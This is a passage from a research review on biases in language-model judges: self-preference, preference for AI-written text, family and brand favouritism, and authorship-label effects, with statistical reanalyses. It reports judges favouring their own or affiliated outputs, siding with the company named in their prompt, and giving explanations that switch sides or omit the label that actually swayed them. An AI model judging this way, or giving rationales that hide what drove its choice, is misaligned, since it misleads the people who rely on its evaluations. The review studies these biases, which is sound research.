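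Their explanation is that passages labelled relevant also tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same ways, so a retriever that learns to use these features as a shortcut to relevance will favour AI text, even if its training data contained none. Predictability and word rarity correlated only weakly with the retrievers' scores, so they can make up at most part of the shortcut.

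This shows that a system can acquire a preference for AI text without identifying who wrote it. Chat models could acquire one in a similar way, since developers fine-tune them on answers that people like, but these experiments didn't test that. The product results cast doubt on the simplest version of this explanation, because people preferred the human-written descriptions.

### When the facts matter more than the style

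Many chatbots answer questions by retrieving passages and writing a reply based on them, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B favour AI text in this setting. Both models paraphrased human passages that contained the answer to a question, then scored the passages from 1 to 5.

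When asked to rate general quality, GPT-3.5 gave an average score of 4.00 to human passages from one dataset and 4.13 to its own versions. When asked to rate how suitable a passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference on either dataset. Llama 2 still favoured AI text, and its preference grew on one dataset.

The team also planted false answers in the AI passages. This tests whether a preference for AI text can outweigh accuracy, which comparisons of identical products can't show. GPT-3.5 rated its own false passages slightly above true human ones for quality (4.09 to 4.00), but below them for suitability (3.00 to 3.27). In this case, the preference for AI text outweighed accuracy when the prompt asked about quality, but disappeared when the prompt focused on the facts.

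Llama 2 was less consistent. On the same dataset, it scored its own false passages above true human ones even when asked about suitability (3.31 to 2.90). But when it was given one passage of each kind and had to answer the question, it relied on the true human passage 81% of the time.

The title of the paper is therefore too broad. Both models are also old, and the absence of bias depended on how the AI passages were written. In the main experiments, the AI paraphrased human text. In a smaller test with 100 passages, the models wrote new passages directly from the question and its answer. GPT-3.5 preferred these AI passages 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other, although the human passages were also correct. These AI passages address the question more directly, so some of this preference may be justified. The result also suggests that a website could attract an AI reader by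 having a model write pages around the questions people are likely to ask.

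## Separating preference for a model's own text from preference for AI text

Even if a judge has no preference for its own model, it may pick that model's text over a person's because models in general favour the text, because the wording is familiar, or because the text gives the right answer. Laurito and colleagues tested five judges, only one of which was GPT-4, and all five usually chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the sellers'. *Self-preference* means favouring one's own model's output over comparable output from other sources, so a study's result depends on which outputs it treats as comparable.

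### Recognition and familiarity

An early explanation for self-preference was that judges recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested three models on news summaries and found that self-preference rose with a model's ability to identify its own output. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) points out that this is only a correlation. A model may write in a style that it also rates highly, and it would then favour that style whoever wrote the text.

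Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead. They measured it by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model. LLM judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model mostly chooses tokens to which it assigns a high probability.

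If a model judge prefers its own text because that text is familiar, it should also favour text by other models with similar training. It could then prefer its own text to a person's without preferring it to another model's. To test this, researchers need several models that judge one another's text as well as their own.

### Measuring the own-model premium

The data from Laurito and colleagues allow this test, because the same five models wrote and judged the texts. For each kind of text, Żatuchin put the results in a table with a row for each generator and a column for each judge. Each cell gives the share of valid choices in which the judge picked the AI text over the human one.

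An invented table with two models shows why a judge's rate of choosing its own text can mislead.

| | Model A judges | Model B judges |
|---|---|---|
| A's text against a human's | 90% | 80% |
| B's text against a human's | 70% | 60% |

Models A and B both choose A's text 20 points more often than B's, so A's apparent self-preference reflects a preference both judges share. A also chooses AI text 10 points more often than B does, whichever model wrote it. These two effects account for every number in the table.

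Żatuchin's model separates the same effects. The share *y* of choices for generator *i*'s text by judge *j* is

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall level, *a*ᵢ is the general appeal of generator *i*'s text, *b*ⱼ is judge *j*'s general leaning toward AI text, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. The term γ, the *own-model premium*, applies only when the judge and the generator are the same model.

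In a complete table, γ is the average of the diagonal cells, where models judge their own text, minus the average of the off-diagonal cells. Each generator and each judge appears once on the diagonal and four times off it. Both averages therefore contain μ, the average *a* and the average *b*, which cancel in the subtraction. For products, γ is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013, or +1.3 percentage points.

| | Judging own text | Judging other models' text | Own-model premium (points) | *p* |
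|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | 0.74 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +1.9 | 0.14 |

The 95% interval for the pooled premium runs from −0.8 to +4.6 points, so the data are compatible with no premium or a small one.

The *p*-values come from a permutation test. If it makes no difference whether a judge wrote the text, pairing each generator with some other judge as its supposed "self" should give similar premiums. Five judges can be paired with five generators in 120 ways. Żatuchin calculated the pooled premium for each pairing, and 17 were at least as large as the real one, so *p* = 17/120 = 0.14.

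Comparing cells is safer than treating each of the 21,828 valid choices as independent, because the cells varied about four times as much as chance in individual choices would predict. Part of this variation arose because some judges gave different results when the same test was run again. Treating the choices as independent would have made the pooled premium look highly significant.

Position bias could also have hidden a model's extra preference for its own text. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions only 63% of the time, partly because its choice depended on position in 72% of those comparisons, compared with 26% of the comparisons with other models' descriptions. Among items for which Llama chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own descriptions over the other models' by only 1.9 points.

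Position decided only 26% of the comparisons with other models' descriptions. When Llama chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own descriptions over the other models' by just 1.9 points.

The test had an 80% chance of detecting a pooled premium of 3.4 points and a 97% chance of detecting one of 5 points. The five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did, so any average own-model premium in these data is much smaller than the shared preference for AI text. However, judges that favour their own text can offset judges that avoid it when results are averaged, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* found both kinds of judge.

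Żatuchin declares a commercial interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and whether models share the same preferences is relevant to that business. This interest is a reason to check the work rather than dismiss it, because anyone can recalculate the premium from the original team's public counts.

### When a model's own text repeats its own answer

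Żatuchin applied the same method to a table from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and found a much larger premium. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. On the study's measure of leaning toward the AI-written passage, the own-model premium was +0.148. Four models allow only 24 possible pairings, and none of the other 23 gave a premium as large (*p* = 1/24 = 0.042). The 95% interval was wide, from +0.001 to +0.296.

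However, a model's own passage also repeats the answer the model would have given without any passage. Suppose a model's training leads it to answer that a bridge opened in 1932. It writes a passage with that date, then sees a retrieved passage that gives 1934. If it follows its own passage, it may do so because of the date, and it might equally follow another model's passage that gave 1932. The product descriptions avoid this problem because both versions describe the same item from the same facts.

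The extra preference may also be partly for text from the same model family. The four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, and they favored passages from models in their own family almost as strongly as passages they had written themselves. Related models probably give similar answers, so this result fits either explanation.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

When questions have known answers, researchers can check whether a model that prefers its own answer is right to do so. Chen and colleagues had 11 models compare their answers with those of seven fixed opponents on mathematics, factual questions and code. Models that solved more problems were better at picking the correct answer, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. They also chose their own answers more often, but mostly when those answers were right.

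The exception was Qwen2.5-72B's tendency to choose its own mathematics answer even when that answer was wrong. On factual questions, it chose its own wrong answer over a correct one 73% of the time. These errors are serious, but they do not establish self-preference, because a model that calculates 17 × 24 as 398 is likely to make the same mistake when it judges, and would then accept 398 no matter who wrote it.

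In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a judge would vote for its own wrong answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the probability again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

On factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 67.6%, compared with about 50.5% for other models' wrong answers, a difference of 17.1 points. Most of its apparent self-preference was therefore a general failure to spot wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers a probability 12.6 points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers.

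Later papers summarise this study in two ways that seem to conflict, but one describes the size of the effect and the other the number of significant tests. Some report that the study explains about 90% of self-preference, because the comparison accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. Others report that about half of the earlier cases survive, because 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset still showed statistically significant self-preference.

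Self-preference can fall sharply and still be statistically significant, because even a small effect can be significant. On coding problems, Llama 3.1 8B's measured self-preference fell from 29.6 points to 1.0, which was still significant. On mathematics, the average reduction was about 99%, but that average includes judges that ended up below zero, which offset larger remaining effects in others. Qwen2.5-72B still had 20.0 of its original 54.1 points, although this was measured on only 20 questions.

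The comparison also weakens the early evidence for self-recognition. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points lower than other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on its judgment.

Two wrong answers can differ, and a judge may favour its own because it repeats the judge's particular mistake. To check this, the team also ran the comparison using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise.

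This distinction may also explain conflicting results about reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent reduction in self-preference after subtracting the comparison, and some Qwen models showed more of it. Reasoning may help a judge find mistakes without making it less partial to its own answers.

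### Larger effects in newer models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found a much larger effect in eight 2026 models. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, then ranked all eight unsigned answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

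When averaged over all eight models, this calculation is the same as Żatuchin's, except that it uses ranks instead of shares. An answer that rises one place beats one more of its seven competitors, so a rise of 1.22 places increases the share of competitors it beats by 1.22/7, or about 17 percentage points. The pooled premium in the older data was 1.9 points.

The models are newer, but the task is also different. Two adverts for a kettle contain much the same facts, whereas two medical answers can recommend different treatments or cite different evidence. A model that gives weight to certain evidence will tend to include it when it answers and favor answers that include it when it judges. Comparing ranks does not correct for this. The doctors' review was still incomplete, so the study cannot show how often the models ranked worse answers above better ones.

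Its results also show that the judge with the largest effect is not necessarily the most partial. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, yet its effect was only 0.97 places because the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average, which left little room to rise.

Checklists leave less room for differences in taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models decide whether outputs met specific yes-or-no criteria, called rubrics. For code, each criterion was a test that a computer could run, so the right verdict was known. They measured how often each judge marked a test as passed when the program had failed it, then divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models.

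A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 cannot have wrongly passed more than 100% of the failed tests for its own programs, so it wrongly passed at most about 5% of those for unrelated models' programs. That low error rate is part of the reason its ratio is so high. Most other judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2. When the criteria were simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, which is not clearly different from 1.

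GPT-5 was also the best programmer, so its mistakes may have been harder to spot. The team therefore compared it with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell but stayed between 5 and 13. This does not prove that GPT-5 favoured code because it was its own, since a model that misreads a problem when writing a program, and misreads it the same way when judging, will pass its own faulty program.

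On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for its general strictness. The small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own answers almost 11 points higher. The two Llama models scored their own answers less leniently than those of unrelated models.

### Text from related models

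A judge can also favour text by a related model. In the coding test, gpt-oss-120B was about six times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed tests as those of unrelated models, and nine times as likely to wrongly pass those of GPT-5, which also comes from OpenAI. A preference for its own output therefore cannot fully explain the bias.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that training can pass on the features a judge favours. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three original models then compared the outputs of the fine-tuned copies.

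The team's score measures how far a student's win rate with its related judge exceeds its average win rate across the two judges. Suppose a student wins 60% of the time with GPT-4o, its related judge, and 40% with Gemini. The average is 50%, so the win rate with the related judge is (60 − 50)/50 = 20% above average. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students in a pair.

With Mistral 7B as the smaller model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as those that wrote the training answers, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. For GPT-4o and Llama, however, the score was close to zero.

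Similar patterns occur in judges that handle images as well as text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) compared Qwen-based models with one another and found that they favoured the related model in nine of 12 pairings. But in the data from Laurito and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no sign of favouring each other. The estimated family effect was −2.2 points, though one pair of related models is too few to support a firm conclusion.

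### How much recognition and familiarity explain

Judges favoured their students' text without being able to identify it, which makes the students a good test of the recognition theory. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their students' answers, they were right 30% to 53% of the time, about as often as guessing or less. A small program trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. The text therefore had distinctive features, which could affect a judge's choice even if the judge could not name the source. Removing stylistic features from the answers roughly halved the score for the GPT and Gemini pair.

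Naming the source does not seem to add much to self-preference. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* repeated 200 of its medical questions with the models' names attached, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If judges had favoured their own answers because they knew who wrote them, the names should have strengthened the effect.

Pombal and colleagues found some evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference. They asked nine of their judge models whether each output was their own. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judges correctly identified as their own, and 0.72 for their own programs that they failed to identify. But the causation could be reversed, because a judge that rates a program favorably may be more likely to identify it as its own.

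They also tested familiarity by grouping outputs by perplexity. If predictability explained self-preference, a judge should treat its own programs and equally predictable ones by other models alike. The ratio for code was still 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of outputs, so familiarity does not fully explain self-preference, at least for code.

Style matters more in some tasks than in others. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed style from the task by having models select story constraints from a shared list instead of writing prose. When the selections had no labels, the judges did not favour their own.

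### When a prompt tells the model which model it is

Lehr and colleagues studied a different effect, in which a model favours whatever name its prompt gives it. They asked models to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. Through the API, the figure was 53%, which was not significantly different from chance.

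The likely reason was the system prompt, the instructions that a company or developer places before the user's message. The website's prompt appears to begin with a statement that the model is ChatGPT, while the interface supplied no such statement. When the team added one, the preference for GPT over Gemini returned, at 94%. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, the preference for GPT dropped to 0.2%. The change was less complete for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which no longer significantly favoured either name when told that it was ChatGPT.

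The assigned name also affected ratings of products and people. In one test, GPT-4o rated the safety of hospital chatbots on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. The ratings significantly favoured the assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered security software and job candidates who had praised one of the models.

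Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play, because instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference. That argument is not decisive, because a model can keep writing in the character of ChatGPT while failing to follow an instruction to be neutral. Their other control is more informative. Telling the model "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, so mentioning the name was not enough to cause it.

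None of these tests asked a model to judge its own writing, so they cannot explain why judges favour their own unsigned answers. But they show that the same model can favour a company's products when used through a website and be neutral when used through the API. A researcher who tests only one of these access routes may miss a bias that users encounter in the other.

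## Testing how authorship labels change a model's judgment

A prompt can also state who wrote the text. If the judge's verdict changes when only the stated author changes, the judge shows *attribution bias*. This bias matters wherever people disclose that they used AI or lie about it.

### Blind, open-label and counterfactual conditions

Haverals and Martin took their passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells in 99 styles one dull story about a quarrel on a bus. They chose 30 styles from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and Cockney dialect. GPT-4 then rewrote the book's plainest version in each style, following a brief instruction. Judges saw both passages for a style and picked the one that matched the style better.

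In the *blind* condition, the passages were labeled only A and B. In the *open-label* condition, they carried their true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". In the *counterfactual* condition, the researchers swapped these labels. Each of the 556 people saw only one condition, so nobody could notice the swap. Thirteen models did the same task, repeating each comparison three times.

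| Condition | Label on GPT-4's passage | Models choosing GPT-4's passage | People choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Open-label | AI | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Counterfactual | Human | 64.1% | 61.5% |

The label effect is 29.8 − 64.1 = −34.3 percentage points for models and 47.8 − 61.5 = −13.7 for people. Both groups favored whichever passage had the human label, and the models' shift was 2.5 times as large.

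Swapping the labels changes GPT-4's passage from an AI label to a human one and Queneau's from a human label to an AI one, so the −34.3 points combine two moves away from the blind condition. With the models as judges, GPT-4's passage lost 19.6 points under correct labels and gained 14.7 under swapped labels. The 19.6-point loss is the more useful figure for measuring the effect of honest disclosure.

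Even that loss mixes a penalty for the AI label with a bonus for the human label, because the two labels always appeared together. A researcher could separate these effects by labeling only one passage in each pair, or by having judges score single passages with and without a label.

All 13 models favoured the human label. The standardised effect size (Cohen's *h*) ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0.28 for people. But each model gave only about 90 answers per condition, so the difference between Llama 4 Maverick and people could be due to chance.

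### Other labels and other AI writers

The original labels were unbalanced, since they contrasted a passage "written" by a famous author with one "generated" by a computer program. The styles also came from Queneau's book, so a judge might reasonably take his name as evidence that the passage attributed to him fitted the style.

To check this, Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models, using two other pairs of labels. One pair was "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and the other was "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Both produced shifts of similar size in the same direction, so Queneau's fame cannot be the main cause. The shift also remained when they turned off the randomness in the models' output.

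A second study tested whether the effect depended on GPT-4's writing. It added GPT-4 to the 13 models, and each of the 14 wrote its own version of all 30 styles. Every model then judged every AI passage against Queneau's. The judges chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% with swapped ones, a label effect of −25.8 points.

The effect varied from −70.0 to +6.7 points across the 196 pairings of judge and writer. Each pairing covered only 30 styles, so some of this range is noise. All the human passages still came from one book, and the judges only had to match a style, so neither study shows how large the effect would be for other kinds of writing.

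### Explanations that switch sides

One of the 30 styles is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, here *e*. Wright's version never uses the letter, but GPT-4's uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9% of runs when the labels were correct and 63.9% when they were swapped. In one explanation, GPT-4o Mini praised GPT-4's version for leaving out the letter throughout.

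Haverals and Martin interpret this as leniency toward a supposed human author. The models may instead have failed to spot the mistakes. They process tokens rather than letters and are known to be bad at spelling tasks, so they may have relied on the label because they couldn't check the spelling themselves. The figure for people changed in the opposite direction, from 38.7% to 18.2%, but with only 31 and 33 people in the two conditions, that could be chance.

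The Cockney passages had no such rule. Wright respelled many words to imitate the accent, while GPT-4 mostly used slang in standard spelling. The models chose GPT-4's passage in 9 of 39 runs with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped labels. The models' explanations changed too. In the second study, GPT-4o Mini praised Wright's spellings as lively when her passage was correctly labeled, but called the passage "overly exaggerated and difficult to follow" when it was labeled as AI-written.

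To find out how common such reversals are, the team compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. Each pair came from one model judging the same two passages twice, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. Three language models identified the kinds of argument in each explanation and which passage each argument supported.

The judge's choice changed in 32.5% of the pairs. When the judge used an argument about following a formal rule both times, it switched which passage the argument supported in 30.1% of pairs, compared with 9.0% for arguments about clarity. For every kind of argument, at least 85% of the switches favored the passage with the human label.

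The models' explanations don't show why the label mattered, because the models chose first and then justified the choice. At least one argument switched sides in 96% of pairs where the choice changed, compared with about 1% of pairs where it stayed the same.

People may be unable to tell from a model's explanation that an authorship label influenced its choice. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by attaching invented labels to 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories, then asking for a choice and a reason. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the second to a language model, and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. None of the reasons, for stories or factual answers, mentioned a label.

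### When people and models respond differently

The label effect depends on the task. Swapping the human and AI labels produced a shift of −16 points for GPT-4o and −22 for Gemini on the stories, but only −4 and −6 on the factual answers.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found the same pattern. All six models it tested on stories shifted toward the human label, from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B shifted by 11 to 25 points on stories, but by only 6 or 7 on factual answers.

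In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied each answer's true author and its label independently. They took 150 health questions that professionals had answered and had GPT-4o write answers of similar length and format. Each answer appeared under the label "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated". Forty people without medical training rated their trust in a sample of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

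| True author | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The AI label lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.14 points, but people trusted GPT-4o's answers 0.22 to 0.25 points more than the professionals' answers under the same label. With accurate labels, people still trusted GPT-4o's answers more, at 3.78 to 3.67, but the gap was roughly half as large.

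Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight showed more trust in GPT-4o's answers than in the professionals', and more trust in the same answer when it was labeled as human, although the label effect was not significant for every model.

In another test, people responded strongly to labels but models barely did. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people and three models rate the logical accuracy of online comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each person saw either the same source label on every comment or no labels.

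People gave the fallacious comments an average rating of 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. The human label therefore raised their ratings, and the AI label did not lower them. The Queneau experiment could not separate these two effects. The label made little difference to people's ratings of sound comments. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, no two labels produced significantly different ratings after correction for multiple comparisons.

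The health study and the fallacy study both tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 using ratings of single texts, so differences between models or answer formats are unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The task is a more likely explanation. A judge can find a fallacy by reading the comment, but may be unable to check whether a health answer is trustworthy and so rely more on the label. The finding that models are 2.5 times as sensitive to labels as people therefore applies to matching literary styles, not to judging in general.

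### Which human and which AI the label names

A label can describe a human author as anyone from an expert to a stranger, and the description affects the result. Marioriyad and colleagues report that judges rank the expert label highest, followed by human, language model and unknown source.

The evidence for the top of this order is limited. The team tested the expert label only with GPT-4o on factual answers, where that label gained 18 points over "unknown source" and the plain human label gained 7. They did not compare the two labels directly.

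At the bottom of the order, the language-model label beat "unknown source" by 4 or 5 points for both judges and both kinds of text. Each comparison used 100 pairs, so the net difference was only four or five choices. It still shows why the comparison label matters, since a study that compared AI labels only with unknown sources would report a slight leaning toward AI.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested a wider range of labels on political and social topics. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, 4,800 in all. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions.

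One condition gave no author. The others credited the statement to "a person", a person from France, China or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name. This produced 4,800 × 4 × 10 = 192,000 ratings. With no author given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer, which is close to the maximum.

The effects of the AI labels were mostly small and varied in direction. When the prompt credited a statement to the judge itself, average agreement fell for three of the four models and rose slightly for o3-mini, but it generally stayed above 85%. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral agreed more with statements credited to itself (98.3%) than with those credited to the other models (about 95%).

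The label "a person from China" had a larger effect. Compared with no stated author, it lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points across all topics and by 24.4 points on international politics. Agreement on that topic also fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 points for o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not significant.

The plain label "a person" did not produce the same drop, so the cause was the author's nationality, not their being human. For example, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was credited to "a person" and 0% when it was credited to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, the position that Taiwan is part of China. Researchers who used "a person from China" as their only human label could mistake this reaction for a bias toward AI.

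A model's judgment can also depend on which AI the label names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write ten blog posts each and judge all 30. The label "Claude" tended to raise scores and "Gemini" to lower them. Claude chose its own posts as the best 60% of the time when the labels were correct, but only 18% of the time when its posts were labeled as Gemini's.

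Gemini also penalized its own name, choosing its own posts 45% of the time without labels but 11% of the time with correct ones. Thirty posts are too few to establish a general ranking of companies, but the result shows that a model given a label such as "written by GPT-4" can react to the brand as well as to AI authorship.

Saraf and colleagues also conclude that judges favour text they believe is their own, but two of their main examples suggest the opposite. Gemini chose its own posts 51% of the time when they were labelled "Claude", and Claude chose its own posts 54% of the time when they were labelled "ChatGPT".

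### Labels that name the judge as the author

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* left model names out of its labels to separate self-preference from reputation. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ideas from a list of 200 instead of writing prose.

In the first experiment, the ten models scored all 300 selections without labels, from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, while Qwen3.6-35B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower. But nearly every model gave Kimi's selections high scores, so Kimi may have scored them higher because they were better.

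The estimated own-model premium, which adjusts for the judge's generosity and the quality of the selections, was +0.181 points with all ten judges. It fell to +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which both used just two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each quality.

A judge that barely varies its scores can look biased toward itself. Suppose most judges give one model's selections a 4 and everyone else's a 5, but that model gives everything a 5.5. Because the analysis uses the other judges' one-point gap as its baseline, the model appears to add about a point to its own selections, even though it scores them the same as everyone else's.

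Dropping two judges can look like choosing the data to suit the result, so the researchers also repeated the analysis with all ten, allowing the effect to differ between judges. The average was still +0.181, but the individual judges differed widely and the 95% interval for the average ran from −0.08 to +0.44, which is compatible with no average self-preference or a modest one.

The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had given nearly equal blind scores. The judge then scored each selection separately, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model".

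| Who made the selection | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, and the true source changed it by at most 0.02. Compared with the blind scores, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for selections labelled as its own (by 0.28), and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's (by 0.34).

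This split between bonus and penalty is less certain than the gap between the labels, because the labelled prompts also said that the items had been chosen as the most useful for writing a story, and the blind prompt did not.

When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the judges' overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and their novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered their feasibility scores by 0.12.

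### Why a self-label and an AI label can pull in opposite directions

The labels "your own selection" and "another language model" both attribute the selection to an AI, so the difference in how the judge responds to them measures a preference for itself over other AIs, not for AI over humans. Labeling a selection as the judge's own can trigger both a bias in favor of its own work and a bias against AI work.

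Suppose a judge gives a story 5.0 when the label names a human and 4.4 when it names another language model, a penalty of 0.6 for AI authorship. If the judge adds 0.4 for its own work, the same story gets 4.8 when the label names the judge. A researcher would find self-preference by comparing this score with the one for another model, but a bias toward humans by comparing it with the one for a human. If the AI penalty were only 0.2, the story would get 5.2 when labeled as the judge's own work, more than when labeled as a human's.

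The experiment with story ideas had no human label, so it can't show which effect is stronger. Models also don't always give a bonus to work labelled as their own. Eight of the ten judges scored selections higher with that label than they did blind, but three of the four models that Germani and Spitale tested agreed less with statements credited to themselves. A ceiling effect may have hidden a bonus in that study.

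### Have models absorbed a cultural bias?

Haverals and Martin argue that models learned a human prejudice against artificial creativity, both from their training text and from the human preferences used to fine-tune them. This is plausible, since people showed the same bias on the same passages. But the experiments tested only models that were already trained, so they can't show where the bias came from. Imitation alone also doesn't explain why labels shifted models' judgments more than people's, or why models didn't share people's strong response to labels on fallacious comments.

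Sun and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, in several models whose parameters are public. The models gave more attention per token to the label than to the answer, especially when the label was "human". People also looked at the label more often when it was "human". The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on human preferences may pass human shortcuts on to models, but they acknowledge that attention patterns don't establish a cause.

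A simpler explanation is that models treat many labels as evidence of quality, so they could favour a human label without any special prejudice against AI. GPT-4o's choices between factual answers shifted by 30 points toward an answer when it was dated 2025 rather than 1950. Qwen3 235B's choices between stories shifted by 74 points toward the story whose author was labelled as educated.

Marioriyad and colleagues found that labels giving the author's gender or ethnicity had small and inconsistent effects. Human writing contains plenty of prejudice about both, so prejudice in training text isn't enough to produce a label effect. Developers may have trained models to avoid these biases. If so, the bias against AI labels might also depend on what developers reward in training, such as deference to people or modesty about what AI can do.

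Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing the same model before and after fine-tuning. A bias that is present before fine-tuning probably comes from the training text, while one that appears only afterwards more likely comes from fine-tuning. Researchers could also remove criticism of AI writing from the training data and see whether the bias shrinks, as Hu and colleagues did with sentences about "we" and "they".

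Varying the task would also help show whether models have absorbed human attitudes or simply defer to humans. People often trust algorithms more than other people with numerical forecasts. If models have absorbed human attitudes, an AI label should raise their ratings of a forecast even though it lowers their ratings of a poem. If they simply defer to humans, they should rate both higher with a human label.

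To test whether a model uses the label as evidence of quality, a researcher could state in the prompt that readers liked the AI's earlier passages as much as the human's. The label should then affect the model's judgment less if the model was using it to guess at quality, but just as much if the model has a fixed preference for human authors.

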